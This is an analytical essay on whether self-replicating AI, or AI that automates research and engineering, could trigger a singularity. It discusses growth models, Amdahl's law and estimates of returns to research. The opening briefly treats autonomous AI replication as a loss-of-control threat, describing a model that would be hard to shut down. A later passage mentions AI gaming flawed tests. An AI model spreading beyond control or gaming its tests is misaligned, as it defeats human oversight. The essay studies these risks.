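*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "Speculative" because the two studies it assessed had conflicting results. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about newer ones. Models have clearly improved at the component skills of replication, but it is still uncertain whether one could spread through well-defended networks. A model that did might be very hard to shut down, but spreading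 would not make it more intelligent.

### An AI workforce

A population that doubles every year is 1,024 times larger after ten years and more than a million times larger after twenty. If its members are exact copies, none is more capable than the first. An AI workforce could grow this way without any model copying itself, because its owners could load the same weights onto more chips.

Having more copies of an AI could still transform research if the work divides easily. If a chemist needs to simulate 1,024 candidate materials for a battery, 1,024 copies of a competent AI could finish in the time one copy takes to simulate a single candidate. The copies could also pursue ideas that human laboratories now ignore for lack of staff. But each copy must be good enough to do the work. A million copies of a program that cannot follow a proof will not find the mistake in it, just as Vinge's dog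 would not gain human insight by thinking faster.

A larger workforce can also help pay for its own expansion. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify the ability to scale up an AI workforce as one of three main drivers of much faster economic growth. Doubling the number of workers and machines would roughly double output with existing methods, and more than double it if the extra workers also discovered better methods. Because AI runs on manufactured chips, a richer economy can produce more AI workers in a way that it cannot produce adult human workers.

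Three limits apply:

- **Computers.** Every copy has to run somewhere. If the owners double the number of copies without adding chips, each copy runs at roughly half the speed.
- **Energy.** If one copy needs a kilowatt, 1,024 copies need about a megawatt, which is easy to supply. After twenty doublings, the population needs about a gigawatt, the output of a large nuclear reactor.
- **Tasks that cannot be split.** Suppose a project would take one worker 100 years, including five years of experiments that each depend on the result of the last. With 1,024 workers, it takes just over five years. With a million, it still takes five.

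Research can loosen the first two limits. If a better algorithm halves the computation each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how this could become a loop in which more digital researchers find better algorithms, which allow more digital researchers to run. Replication and improvement are hard to separate here because the technology that runs the copies has to improve, even if no individual copy becomes more intelligent.

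### Factories that build factories

Physical replication is much harder than copying software, because the machines must also produce their own materials, parts and power. The summer 1980 NASA study that Freitas and Gilbreath edited included a plan for doing this on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" factory, including about 12 tons of paving robots and 4.4 tons of mining robots, would land there, expand using local materials, and build duplicates that could also duplicate themselves. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle explain in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much.

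The central engineering problem was closure, the ability of a system to supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it needs. Computer chips were especially difficult, so the designers considered sending them from Earth. They also considered leaving much of the control to people on Earth. Later factories could be better than the first, but only because human designers would send improved plans.

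If each lunar factory took a year to build another, 100 tons of machinery would grow to 102,400 tons in ten years. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), written for Forethought, an institute that studies the effects of AI. They describe a three-stage process in which AI and robots build more robots and factories.

| Stage | What does the physical work | Davidson and Hadshar's estimate |
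|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | People following instructions from AI | Output grows about tenfold within a few years |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots, which also build more robots | Capacity doubles about once a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Tiny machines that build structures atom by atom | Capacity doubles in days or weeks |

Davidson and MacAskill discuss the same stages and the case for weekly doublings in *When will AI transform the physical world?* The nanotechnology estimate is the least secure, because nobody has built such machines. Davidson and Hadshar base it on how production gets cheaper with experience and how fast living things reproduce.

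Better evidence supports the yearly doubling. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast the US economy could grow if machines did all the work and all output was reinvested. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he allowed for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months. In his series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he also allowed production methods to change, and his central estimate for the maximum rate was a doubling every four to eight months.

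Binder avoids much of the closure problem that NASA's team faced, because an industrial economy already makes nearly all of its own inputs except workers. The lunar factory had to fit all its industries into 100 tons. He also argues that production could grow greatly even if robots never do everything. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do the remaining one.

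Binder's calculation gives a maximum speed, not a forecast of when such growth will happen. It assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, and he thinks present systems are not close to that. Even with such AI, he expects a slow start, with electricity generation taking about four years to double the first time. One commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought advanced chips might be the main bottleneck, though probably not enough to prevent fairly rapid growth.

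Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that manufacturers made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and that production had been doubling every six months. Five more doublings would take production past the roughly 500,000 robots a year that current supplies of high-precision gears allow, though Epoch AI expects that limit to rise. This rapid growth is not self-replication, because people still run the factories.

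### Would replication alone be a singularity?

Bacteria replicate without intelligence. Under good conditions, some divide every 20 minutes, so a single cell could in principle have more than 4,000 tonnes of descendants within a day, but the food always runs out first. Nobody calls this a technological singularity, and the popular definition excludes it because bacteria are not AI.

Computer worms are a closer case. A worm is a program that spreads between computers by copying itself, and O'Reilly notes that malicious software has done this "for decades". An ordinary worm is not AI either, but one containing a small language model would be a rapidly self-replicating AI. It would count as a singularity under the popular definition, even if the model had very limited abilities. This seems a good reason to reject the definition as it stands.

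K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who popularised nanotechnology, described a more dramatic example, grey goo, in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined a microscopic machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion machines, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth, if they did not run out of raw materials. Uncontrolled replicators like these might destroy all life, yet Drexler considered them less inspiring than crabgrass. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that useful nanotechnology would not need free-ranging replicators.

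Grey goo would end human affairs as people know them, so it comes close to Ulam's description of a singularity. But a large asteroid would do that too, so an enormous effect on society is not enough to count as a singularity without some advance in technology. Vinge and Chalmers would exclude grey goo because it has no superhuman mind.

The case for calling self-replication a singularity is much stronger if the copies are intelligent. If they could do useful research, a large population of them might speed up technology enough to meet Kurzweil's definition, even if no copy was more intelligent than a good human scientist. This would not meet Vinge's definition unless the group as a whole counted as a superhuman mind. If the copies also designed better successors, and those did the same, the result could be Good's intelligence explosion.

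Binder's economy is harder to classify. It could transform military power and employment within a few years, but his basic calculation assumes no new technology. He expects that assumption to fail within a few doublings, as AI minds come to outnumber human ones and invent better methods. Until then, the economy would grow at a steady rate, because machines of a fixed design can at best keep doubling at the same pace. This is exponential growth, which has no singularity in the mathematical sense. Doubling times can keep shrinking, as they do between Davidson and Hadshar's stages, only if the machines themselves improve.

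## Whether a system that only does research and engineering is enough

I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine would be better than any human at law, fiction and diplomacy, as well as engineering. But his argument depends only on its skill at designing machines. A machine that could not understand a contract or a joke might still design a better machine, which might then design a better one.

A research-and-engineering system is an AI that can do the work of scientists and engineers but may be very bad at everything else, such as arguing a case in court, nursing a patient, winning an election or mending a roof. To be enough, it would have to start a singularity, though it need not be one itself.

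The kind of research also matters. Research on AI happens mostly in software, so a computer can test most new ideas. Research on drugs, batteries or chips also needs laboratories and factories. A system could be excellent at AI research and poor at chemistry.

### PASTA and AI services

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a technology he called PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", which would automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wanted to avoid arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything. He thought something narrower could be enough to make this the most important century in history.

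PASTA could be one system or many. Karnofsky imagined that developers would train different AIs to write papers, design manufacturing processes and criticise the designs, while "manager" AIs assigned the work. Other AIs would act as judges. For example, if one learned to recognise original ideas and another to find errors, developers could use both to train a third to write papers that were original and correct. He expected separate systems to take on more and more tasks, without anyone planning it all as a single project, until some collection of them could do everything in science and technology that once required a person.

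These systems would then work on making more of themselves, so more ideas would lead to more PASTA, which would produce still more ideas. Computers already helped with research in 2021, but Karnofsky saw no such loop, because innovation still depended on people, whose numbers grow slowly. He thought PASTA might also edit its own mind, leading to an intelligence explosion. Even without that, systems only as good as humans at making more PASTA could cause explosive progress.

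PASTA covers more than technical work. Running a drug trial requires recruiting patients and keeping them from dropping out, and building a laboratory requires persuading planning officials. If scientific progress depends on such work, PASTA must by definition be able to do it. A system that couldn't would need people to do it, which might slow the system down.

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler expected AI to develop as a wide range of services, each with a limited task, instead of as a single general agent. Some services would do AI research. One might look for better training methods, for example, while another tested the results. Together they could improve AI faster and faster, although no program would rewrite itself or have goals beyond its own task. One service would develop new ones. If customers wanted an AI to draft wills, the research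 services could build it, even if none of them could draft a will.

### The argument in four premises

Karnofsky and Drexler both suggest that a research-and-engineering system could be enough. The argument has four premises:

1. AI gets better through research and engineering.
2. A system that does all of this work can build its successor without human labour, which closes the loop.
3. The closed loop speeds up.
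4. The gains spread to other fields.

If all four are true, an AI that can only do research and engineering could transform almost everything. The first three are enough for AI to keep getting better at AI research, but without the fourth, it might be of little use for anything else.

### What progress needs besides research

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks increasing computing power drives progress in AI, and he sees new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way. If he is right, even brilliant automated researchers might not make much progress without more chips.

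Even without new chips, such a laboratory could find algorithms that did more with the ones it had. Its chips could run only a limited number of experiments at once, and each new model might take months to train. Researchers at Forethought concluded that both limits would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

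Computing power for experiments would still be severely short. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), Dean Ball expected the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory to grow from a few thousand to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. If a workforce grows a hundredfold while the computing power for experiments only doubles, each worker has a fiftieth as much as before and must choose its experiments much better or make them much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had earlier treated labour as the only input to software progress. When their *AI Futures Model* (2025) added computing power for experiments, their forecast date for superhuman coding moved about a year later.

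AI progress also depends on data. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Dwarkesh Patel, 2026), by a podcast host, describes a study with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, that compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns by predicting text, than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate artificial text, which an automated researcher could presumably do too. The study used public datasets, so it does not measure what leading companies gained from their private data.

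The skills that a research-and-engineering system lacks matter only where people cannot supply them fast enough. Such a system might be unable to raise money, but its owners could do that for it. They could also hire people to sell its inventions and argue with regulators.

Physical experiments are a harder limit to remove. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to develop, two for design and eight for tests on patients. If AI makes the design instant, the drug still takes eight years, so development is only 1.25 times as fast. Better models of the human body might eventually replace some of the tests, but researchers would first have to check those models against results from patients.

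Premise 1 therefore holds better for AI software than for technology in general. AI progress also depends on inputs other than research, but research can make those inputs more productive.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

Premise 2 requires a system that does all the research. Many people doubt that a system can do this, because choosing a good problem may be harder than solving it. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI research depends less on such choices than mathematics does. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

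Patel starts with how quickly AI has progressed in mathematics. In 2023 a leading model could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had taken 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Patel attributes such results to AI's great persistence and superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields.

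The philosopher Toby Ord objects that mathematics is more than proof. He writes that AI has begun to automate proofs but that there is "very little evidence" that it can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel accepts that progress has been lopsided, but he thinks this matters less for AI research than for mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, so the invention of group theory was worth more to them than the answers to most individual questions. Researchers at an AI laboratory mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, and they can use a method that works before anyone has explained why.

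His main example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Others had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to pass information across long sequences. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If so, a system that tried many combinations of known ideas might have found it sooner. But this is easier to say in hindsight, because researchers in 2015 had many other ideas to combine, most of them since forgotten, and testing them all would have taken a lot of computing power.

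Cindy Wu raised a more basic problem on X. Before an AI can improve its score on a test, someone has to devise a test that measures the right thing, and she thinks this is most of the work of building AGI. If the test is bad, the AI may learn to raise its score without becoming more capable. Patel replied that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game and how many open mathematical problems it can solve. He also suggested asking whether an AI trained only on data up to 1700 could work out general relativity.

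Testing how well a system predicts text is quick, but better prediction is not the final goal. Rediscovering relativity would be far more impressive, but a laboratory could hardly use that test to judge every small change to a training method.

*Terence Tao*, Patel's own interview with the mathematician, contains a good counterexample from astronomy. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre of the solar system but gave the planets circular orbits, and his predictions were less accurate than those of Ptolemy's older, Earth-centred model. An AI rewarded only for accurate predictions would have rejected the better theory. The theory survived through a kind of judgment that nobody can yet describe well enough to build into an AI's training.

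AI research is probably closer to well-defined mathematics than to sixteenth-century astronomy, because a laboratory can usually test an idea within weeks or months. Patel's argument is therefore strong for improvements to existing methods. It is weaker for new methods that do worse than the old ones until people have worked on them for years, and some of the largest advances might come from such methods. Ramez Naam also objects, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark. He writes that real research inside OpenAI and Google is messier, and that AI can complete only much shorter tasks there than the benchmarks suggest.

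### Doing the work and setting the direction

An AI may do some research tasks, do all of them under human direction, or set the direction itself. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI used a framework from Epoch AI to sort its agents' work into six phases: choosing research directions, designing approaches, building code and datasets, running experiments, analysing results and communicating findings. An AI that only builds code and runs experiments does some of these tasks. If an AI can do everything except choose the direction, people may still decide what the work is for.

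People might keep that role because the AI chooses badly or because they do not trust it. If it chooses badly, handing over the decisions would waste experiments. If it chooses well, human approval only adds delay, which a laboratory could reduce by approving a month's work at once. The loop therefore stays open in the sense of premise 2 if the research still depends on human ideas, but human supervision alone does not necessarily keep it open.

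The work that people still have to do can limit how much AI speeds up a project. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, and each step has to wait for the one before. If people still need ten of those weeks, even an instant AI can make the project only ten times as fast. If they need just one, the limit is a hundred times. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If AI takes over a share p of the time and works s times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − p) + p/s).

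The economist Noah Smith's newsletter, Noahpinion, quotes Patel's estimate that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work a week as a human one, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop. The estimate is slightly high, because working ten times as fast for all 168 hours of a week gives a factor of 42 over a person who works 40 hours. But even a factor of 50 would not make research 50 times as fast if people still had to do some of the work.

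| Share of sequential time AI takes over | Overall speed if AI is 50 times as fast | Overall speed if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 8.5 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 33.6 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 50 times | No limit |

If an AI does its share of the sequential work instantly, raising that share from 90% to 99% makes the whole process ten times faster, the same gain as going from zero to 90%. Early speed-ups are therefore a poor guide to how close a laboratory is to full automation. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. An AI could produce a doubling like that by doing half the sequential work instantly, even if it did nothing to speed up the other half.

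The table shows shares of time, not of tasks. An AI that wrote every email and fixed every small bug might do 90% of a laboratory's tasks, but if those tasks took up 10% of the sequential time, the project would go only 1.11 times as fast. The shares also include time spent waiting. Better programmers do not shorten a three-month training run unless they find a way to train the model with less computation.

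A laboratory could also reorganise its work to need less human judgment. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas succeeds, but only one in a hundred of the AI's. The AI then needs ten times as many experiments for each success. The laboratory can easily afford to let the AI try everything if each experiment costs a few dollars, but not if each requires a full-scale training run. The importance of choosing ideas well therefore depends partly on how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

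### Where the milestones fall

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company said in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that system would also work under human supervision.

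The AI Futures Project defines a longer series of milestones and separates coding from "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | What it leaves to people |
|---|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined tasks, some worth days of skilled work | Choosing the tasks and judging the results |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | Research that leads to repeated improvements in AI | Supervision |
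| Automated coder (AI Futures) | All of an AI project's coding | Research taste |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures) | All AI research, with taste equal to the best human researcher's | No research that only people can do |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (AI Futures) | AI research far beyond the best human's | No research that only people can do |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI (AI Futures) | Virtually all cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts | Physical work |
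| Superintelligence (AI Futures) | Virtually all cognitive tasks far better than the best humans | Physical work |

"Far beyond" here means that the gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the project's best human researcher is twice the gap between that person and the median researcher. Superintelligence is defined the same way, but the comparison is with the best humans and the median professional across virtually all cognitive tasks.

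The research intern belongs in the upper rows of the arithmetic table, although nobody knows its exact share of sequential time. Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was a minimal share of the work researchers handed over. Researchers might not have asked the agents to plan, so this does not prove that they would plan badly.

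Automating all coding may speed up a laboratory much less than one might expect. If coding takes half the sequential time, even an instant coder can only double the laboratory's pace. The AI Futures Project's definition of an automated coder is also fairly modest, since the system only has to be as productive as a project's human coders would be without AI.

A superhuman AI researcher could do all AI research but might not be able to do anything else. It is the closest of these milestones to a research-and-engineering system, but it is narrower because it need not be good at chemistry or bridge-building. OpenAI's automated AI researcher might be similar or much less capable. OpenAI's definition does not specify how much supervision the system would need.

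The AI Futures forecasters seem to expect little delay between an AI that can do all AI research and one that can do all white-collar work. According to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, in November 2026 they all thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. They put the chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Those forecasts are plausible only if the closed loop works quickly and its gains reach other fields.

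### From better research to everything else

A closed loop speeds up only if AI gets better at finding ideas faster than the remaining ideas get harder to find. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50%.

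Even if the loop speeds up, its gains might stay within AI research. An AI that excels at this research might know little about nursing, as excellent human researchers often do. But premise 4 does not require one system to do both jobs, and the first AI could build another to do the nursing, as in Drexler's account.

Patel gives good evidence that methods developed for one purpose often work for others. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it now also generates images. They first developed reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, on school mathematics and simple coding problems. Patel describes GPT-6, OpenAI's 2026 model, as still narrow, since it can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot be his video editor. Yet it does almost everything far better than GPT-3 did in 2020. He expects automated AI research to produce as much progress in one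 year.

A general method still needs something to learn from. For programming, an automated researcher could generate exercises and check the answers by running the code. For law, it could study published judgments, although these do not record the advice that kept clients out of court. For nursing, it would need information from real patients, and someone would have to obtain their consent. Patel predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times as many training environments as exist now. That would help most where a computer can simulate the work realistically.

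Automating manual work would also require robots. Until robots were good enough, people could do this work by following the AI's instructions, as in the first stage of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe.

People might also be slow to use an AI that could do their work. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), takes recursive self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. An AI could be better than any barrister as soon as its developers finish it, but it could not appear in court until judges or legislators allowed it. Voters might never want an AI as president, however good its policies were.

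Smith thinks a new technology usually spreads one place at a time, as it becomes useful enough in each. When a business adopts it, productivity rises quickly but soon levels off, as happened with electricity. If AI follows this pattern, a research-and-engineering system might transform software and drug design while schools and courts change very little. Premise 4 seems likely to be true of what AI could do, but less likely to be true of how soon people would use it.

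### A verdict for each meaning

| Meaning of "singularity" | Is a research-and-engineering system enough? |
|---|---|
| Rapidly self-improving AI (the popular definition) | Yes, once it improves itself rapidly |
| An intelligence explosion (Good, Chalmers) | Yes, if the loop keeps speeding up and leads to general superintelligence |
| Greater-than-human intelligence (Vinge) | Probably not by itself, but one of its successors might be |
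| Change that permanently transforms human life (Ulam, Kurzweil) | Only if its inventions reach ordinary life |
| A limit to prediction | Probably for technology, less clearly for the rest of life |

The popular definition is the easiest to meet, because it does not require the gains to have effects outside the laboratory. A system that only does research and engineering would not qualify as Good's first ultraintelligent machine, but it could still start the process he described. The result would be an intelligence explosion in his sense only if later machines also became better at other intellectual work.

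Vinge's definition is harder to apply. A system that matched the best human researcher but worked faster would resemble his weak superhumanity, while one that had ideas no human could have would be closer to the strong kind, at least in science. But superhuman ability in one field may not be enough. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess in 1997, and hardly anyone thought the singularity had arrived. Research draws on far more kinds of thinking than chess does, yet a system that could reinvent physics but not understand a family argument would still be a doubtful case of greater-than-human intelligence.

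Ulam's and Kurzweil's descriptions depend less on what kind of mind does the research. If a research-and-engineering system produced cheap fusion power, cures for most diseases and robots that could build houses, and people used them, human life would change beyond recognition, even if the system had no political skill.

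## How strong the feedback must be

A closed loop could still run more and more slowly, if ideas got harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. To compare these two effects, economists use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth. For AI software, it looks like this:

dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is software efficiency, the amount of AI capability that developers get from a given amount of computing power. When S doubles, they can train an equally good model with half the computation. R is the research effort at a given moment, and the constant a sets the overall pace.

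The exponent λ (lambda) describes how well research divides among more workers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling them makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some repeat others' work or wait for others' results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size could keep S growing by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.9, each doubling of S would cut that team's growth rate by 46%.

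The returns to research, r, are λ divided by β. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time cumulative research input doubles.

If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, the usual simplification is that doubling S lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, so R is proportional to S. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

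### Three worked cases

In each of these cases, the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 19% shorter | The same | 23% longer |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 4 weeks | 6 months | 39 months |
| Time until S is 1,024 times larger | 28 months | 5 years | 15 years |
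| Time until S is a million times larger | 31 months | 10 years | 136 years |

With r at 2, the doublings take 6 months, then 4.9, then 4.0, and so on. Each takes about 0.81 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 6/(1 − 0.81), or about 32 months, at which point the formula reaches infinity. This is finite-time growth, like the growth towards Solomonoff's infinity point.

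When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is 0.67, AI keeps designing better AI, as Good described, but each improvement takes longer than the last. An observer who saw only the first doubling could not tell the three cases apart.

An r above 1 makes self-improvement accelerate, but not necessarily rapidly. How sharply it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.03, r would again be 2, but each doubling would be only 2% shorter than the last, and the formula would take 24 years to reach infinity. That time is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling took six years instead of six months, the 32 months in the first case would become 32 years.

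### Why real growth stops

In the first case the fortieth doubling would take 80 minutes, which is too short for any laboratory to train and test a new model. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

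Efficiency also has a limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. Other parts of AI software have improved by factors of thousands and may have much further to go, but every useful computation requires some work from the chip. So the formula must fail by the date at which it predicts infinity, as Solomonoff said of his own, though many doublings could happen first.

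Human population shows how such a formula can fail. A model published in 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth of the time to an infinite population by 2026. The population rose quickly, from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad uses the population example in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue that fast growth today is poor evidence of fast growth over many orders of magnitude. He wants defenders of an intelligence explosion to produce strong evidence, and he gives five reasons to doubt that they have. He does not claim that such an explosion is physically impossible.

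Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take 20 years, and the best-known predictions are of much faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months and approaches infinity at 18 months, passing a thousand times its starting level only about three days before that. One reader of Riley Harris's summary of the paper asked what evidence, short of an actual explosion, would satisfy Thorstad. Another thought he was conflating a very fast takeoff with a slower one that still accelerates. Thorstad's demand seems fair for Bostrom's timetable. It has less force against the claim that r is above 1, since it would not obviously be extraordinary for λ to be larger than β.

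Thorstad's next objection is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. For computer chips, he relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020), which found that keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bostrom had assumed that roughly constant effort produced the steady doublings, which would have made it much easier to argue that smarter designers would speed them up. Thorstad adds that artificial researchers would face the same problem, because it comes from the subject rather than the researchers.

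He is probably right about that, but it does not settle whether growth accelerates, because ideas get harder to find in all three worked cases, including the explosive one. One critic of the paper made this point using Erdil and Besiroglu's work, in which growth can accelerate despite steeply diminishing returns if higher output funds more AI workers. A defender replied that this concerns an economic singularity, not a technological one. However, the same mechanism appears in the software equation, where greater efficiency provides more AI researchers.

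Moore's law is an awkward example for Thorstad. Between 1971 and 2014, chip density doubled about 21 times, while research effort rose 18-fold, or only about four doublings, so r was roughly 5. If chips could have done all the research that improved them, as in Yudkowsky's thought experiment about chip engineers, progress would have sped up enormously unless something else had held it back.

Thorstad expects bottlenecks to hold improvement back. He relies on the reasoning behind Amdahl's law, that the parts of a process that cannot be sped up limit how fast the whole can go. His critics reply that intelligent designers find ways around bottlenecks. For example, a laboratory short of data can use computing power to generate more, or look for methods that need less. They also note that programs became superhuman at chess and Go despite any bottlenecks. The chess and Go examples are a good reply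 to the claim that bottlenecks will keep AI below the human level, but they do not show whether improvement will speed up.

Thorstad's fourth objection concerns physical limits. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are hard to cool, and a new chip factory costs billions. These are strong reasons to doubt that hardware can keep improving at its old pace, but weaker reasons to doubt an explosion in software alone, which by definition would happen without better chips.

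Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponentially more computation brought only linear improvement in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and Thorstad doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Yet linear improvement could sustain exponential growth if each extra point of ability made AI a fixed percentage more productive at research. To test this, researchers need to measure how much each point raises research productivity.

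### Estimates of r

A simple way to estimate r is to divide the number of times software efficiency has doubled by the number of times research input has doubled. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth made similar estimates for Forethought in 2025 and found that r could be above 1. Davidson later guessed that a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting more than ten years of progress into the same time.

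Ho and Whitfill made their own estimates of r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. They measured research input by the number of published papers. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields and highest for language models, but they were so uncertain that the range of estimates extended below 1.

Counting papers is a poor way to measure research effort. For example, language models use "residual connections", which were heavily inspired by work on computer vision, so the count misses some of the effort behind language models. The researchers therefore also tried a more direct measure, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Computing made up roughly two-thirds of research spending, so total research input, weighted by spending, grew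 about 3.2-fold a year. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year over the same period, which gives an r of about 0.96. But this method omits outside research that OpenAI benefited from. If academic research grew more slowly than OpenAI's, including it would raise r.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put r at about 1, since they estimate that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year. Parker Whitfill is an author of both papers, so this is not independent confirmation. The result also depends heavily on how fast software has been improving. Cunningham and colleagues list several published estimates of that rate, and each implies a different r if research effort triples each year.

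| Estimated growth in software efficiency | What it covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times a year | Pre-training of the largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times a year | Pre-training | 1.0 |
| 10 times a year | All stages of training | 2.1 |

Research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for its own coding had increased 100-fold in six months. If effort has grown faster than assumed in the table, the true values of r are lower.

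In late 2026 the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. According to Noah Smith's newsletter, they also showed that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. This makes an explosion less likely, but their conclusion implies only that β is above zero. To rule out an explosion, β would have to be at least as large as λ.

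### How much research each gain adds

The worked cases assume that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. Cunningham and colleagues instead try to measure this effect, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Tripling software efficiency adds about seven points to the score.

If r is 1, research effort has to triple each time efficiency triples, or growth will slow. Seven extra points must therefore make research three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point. Above that threshold, AI progress would accelerate even if no company hired another researcher or bought another chip.

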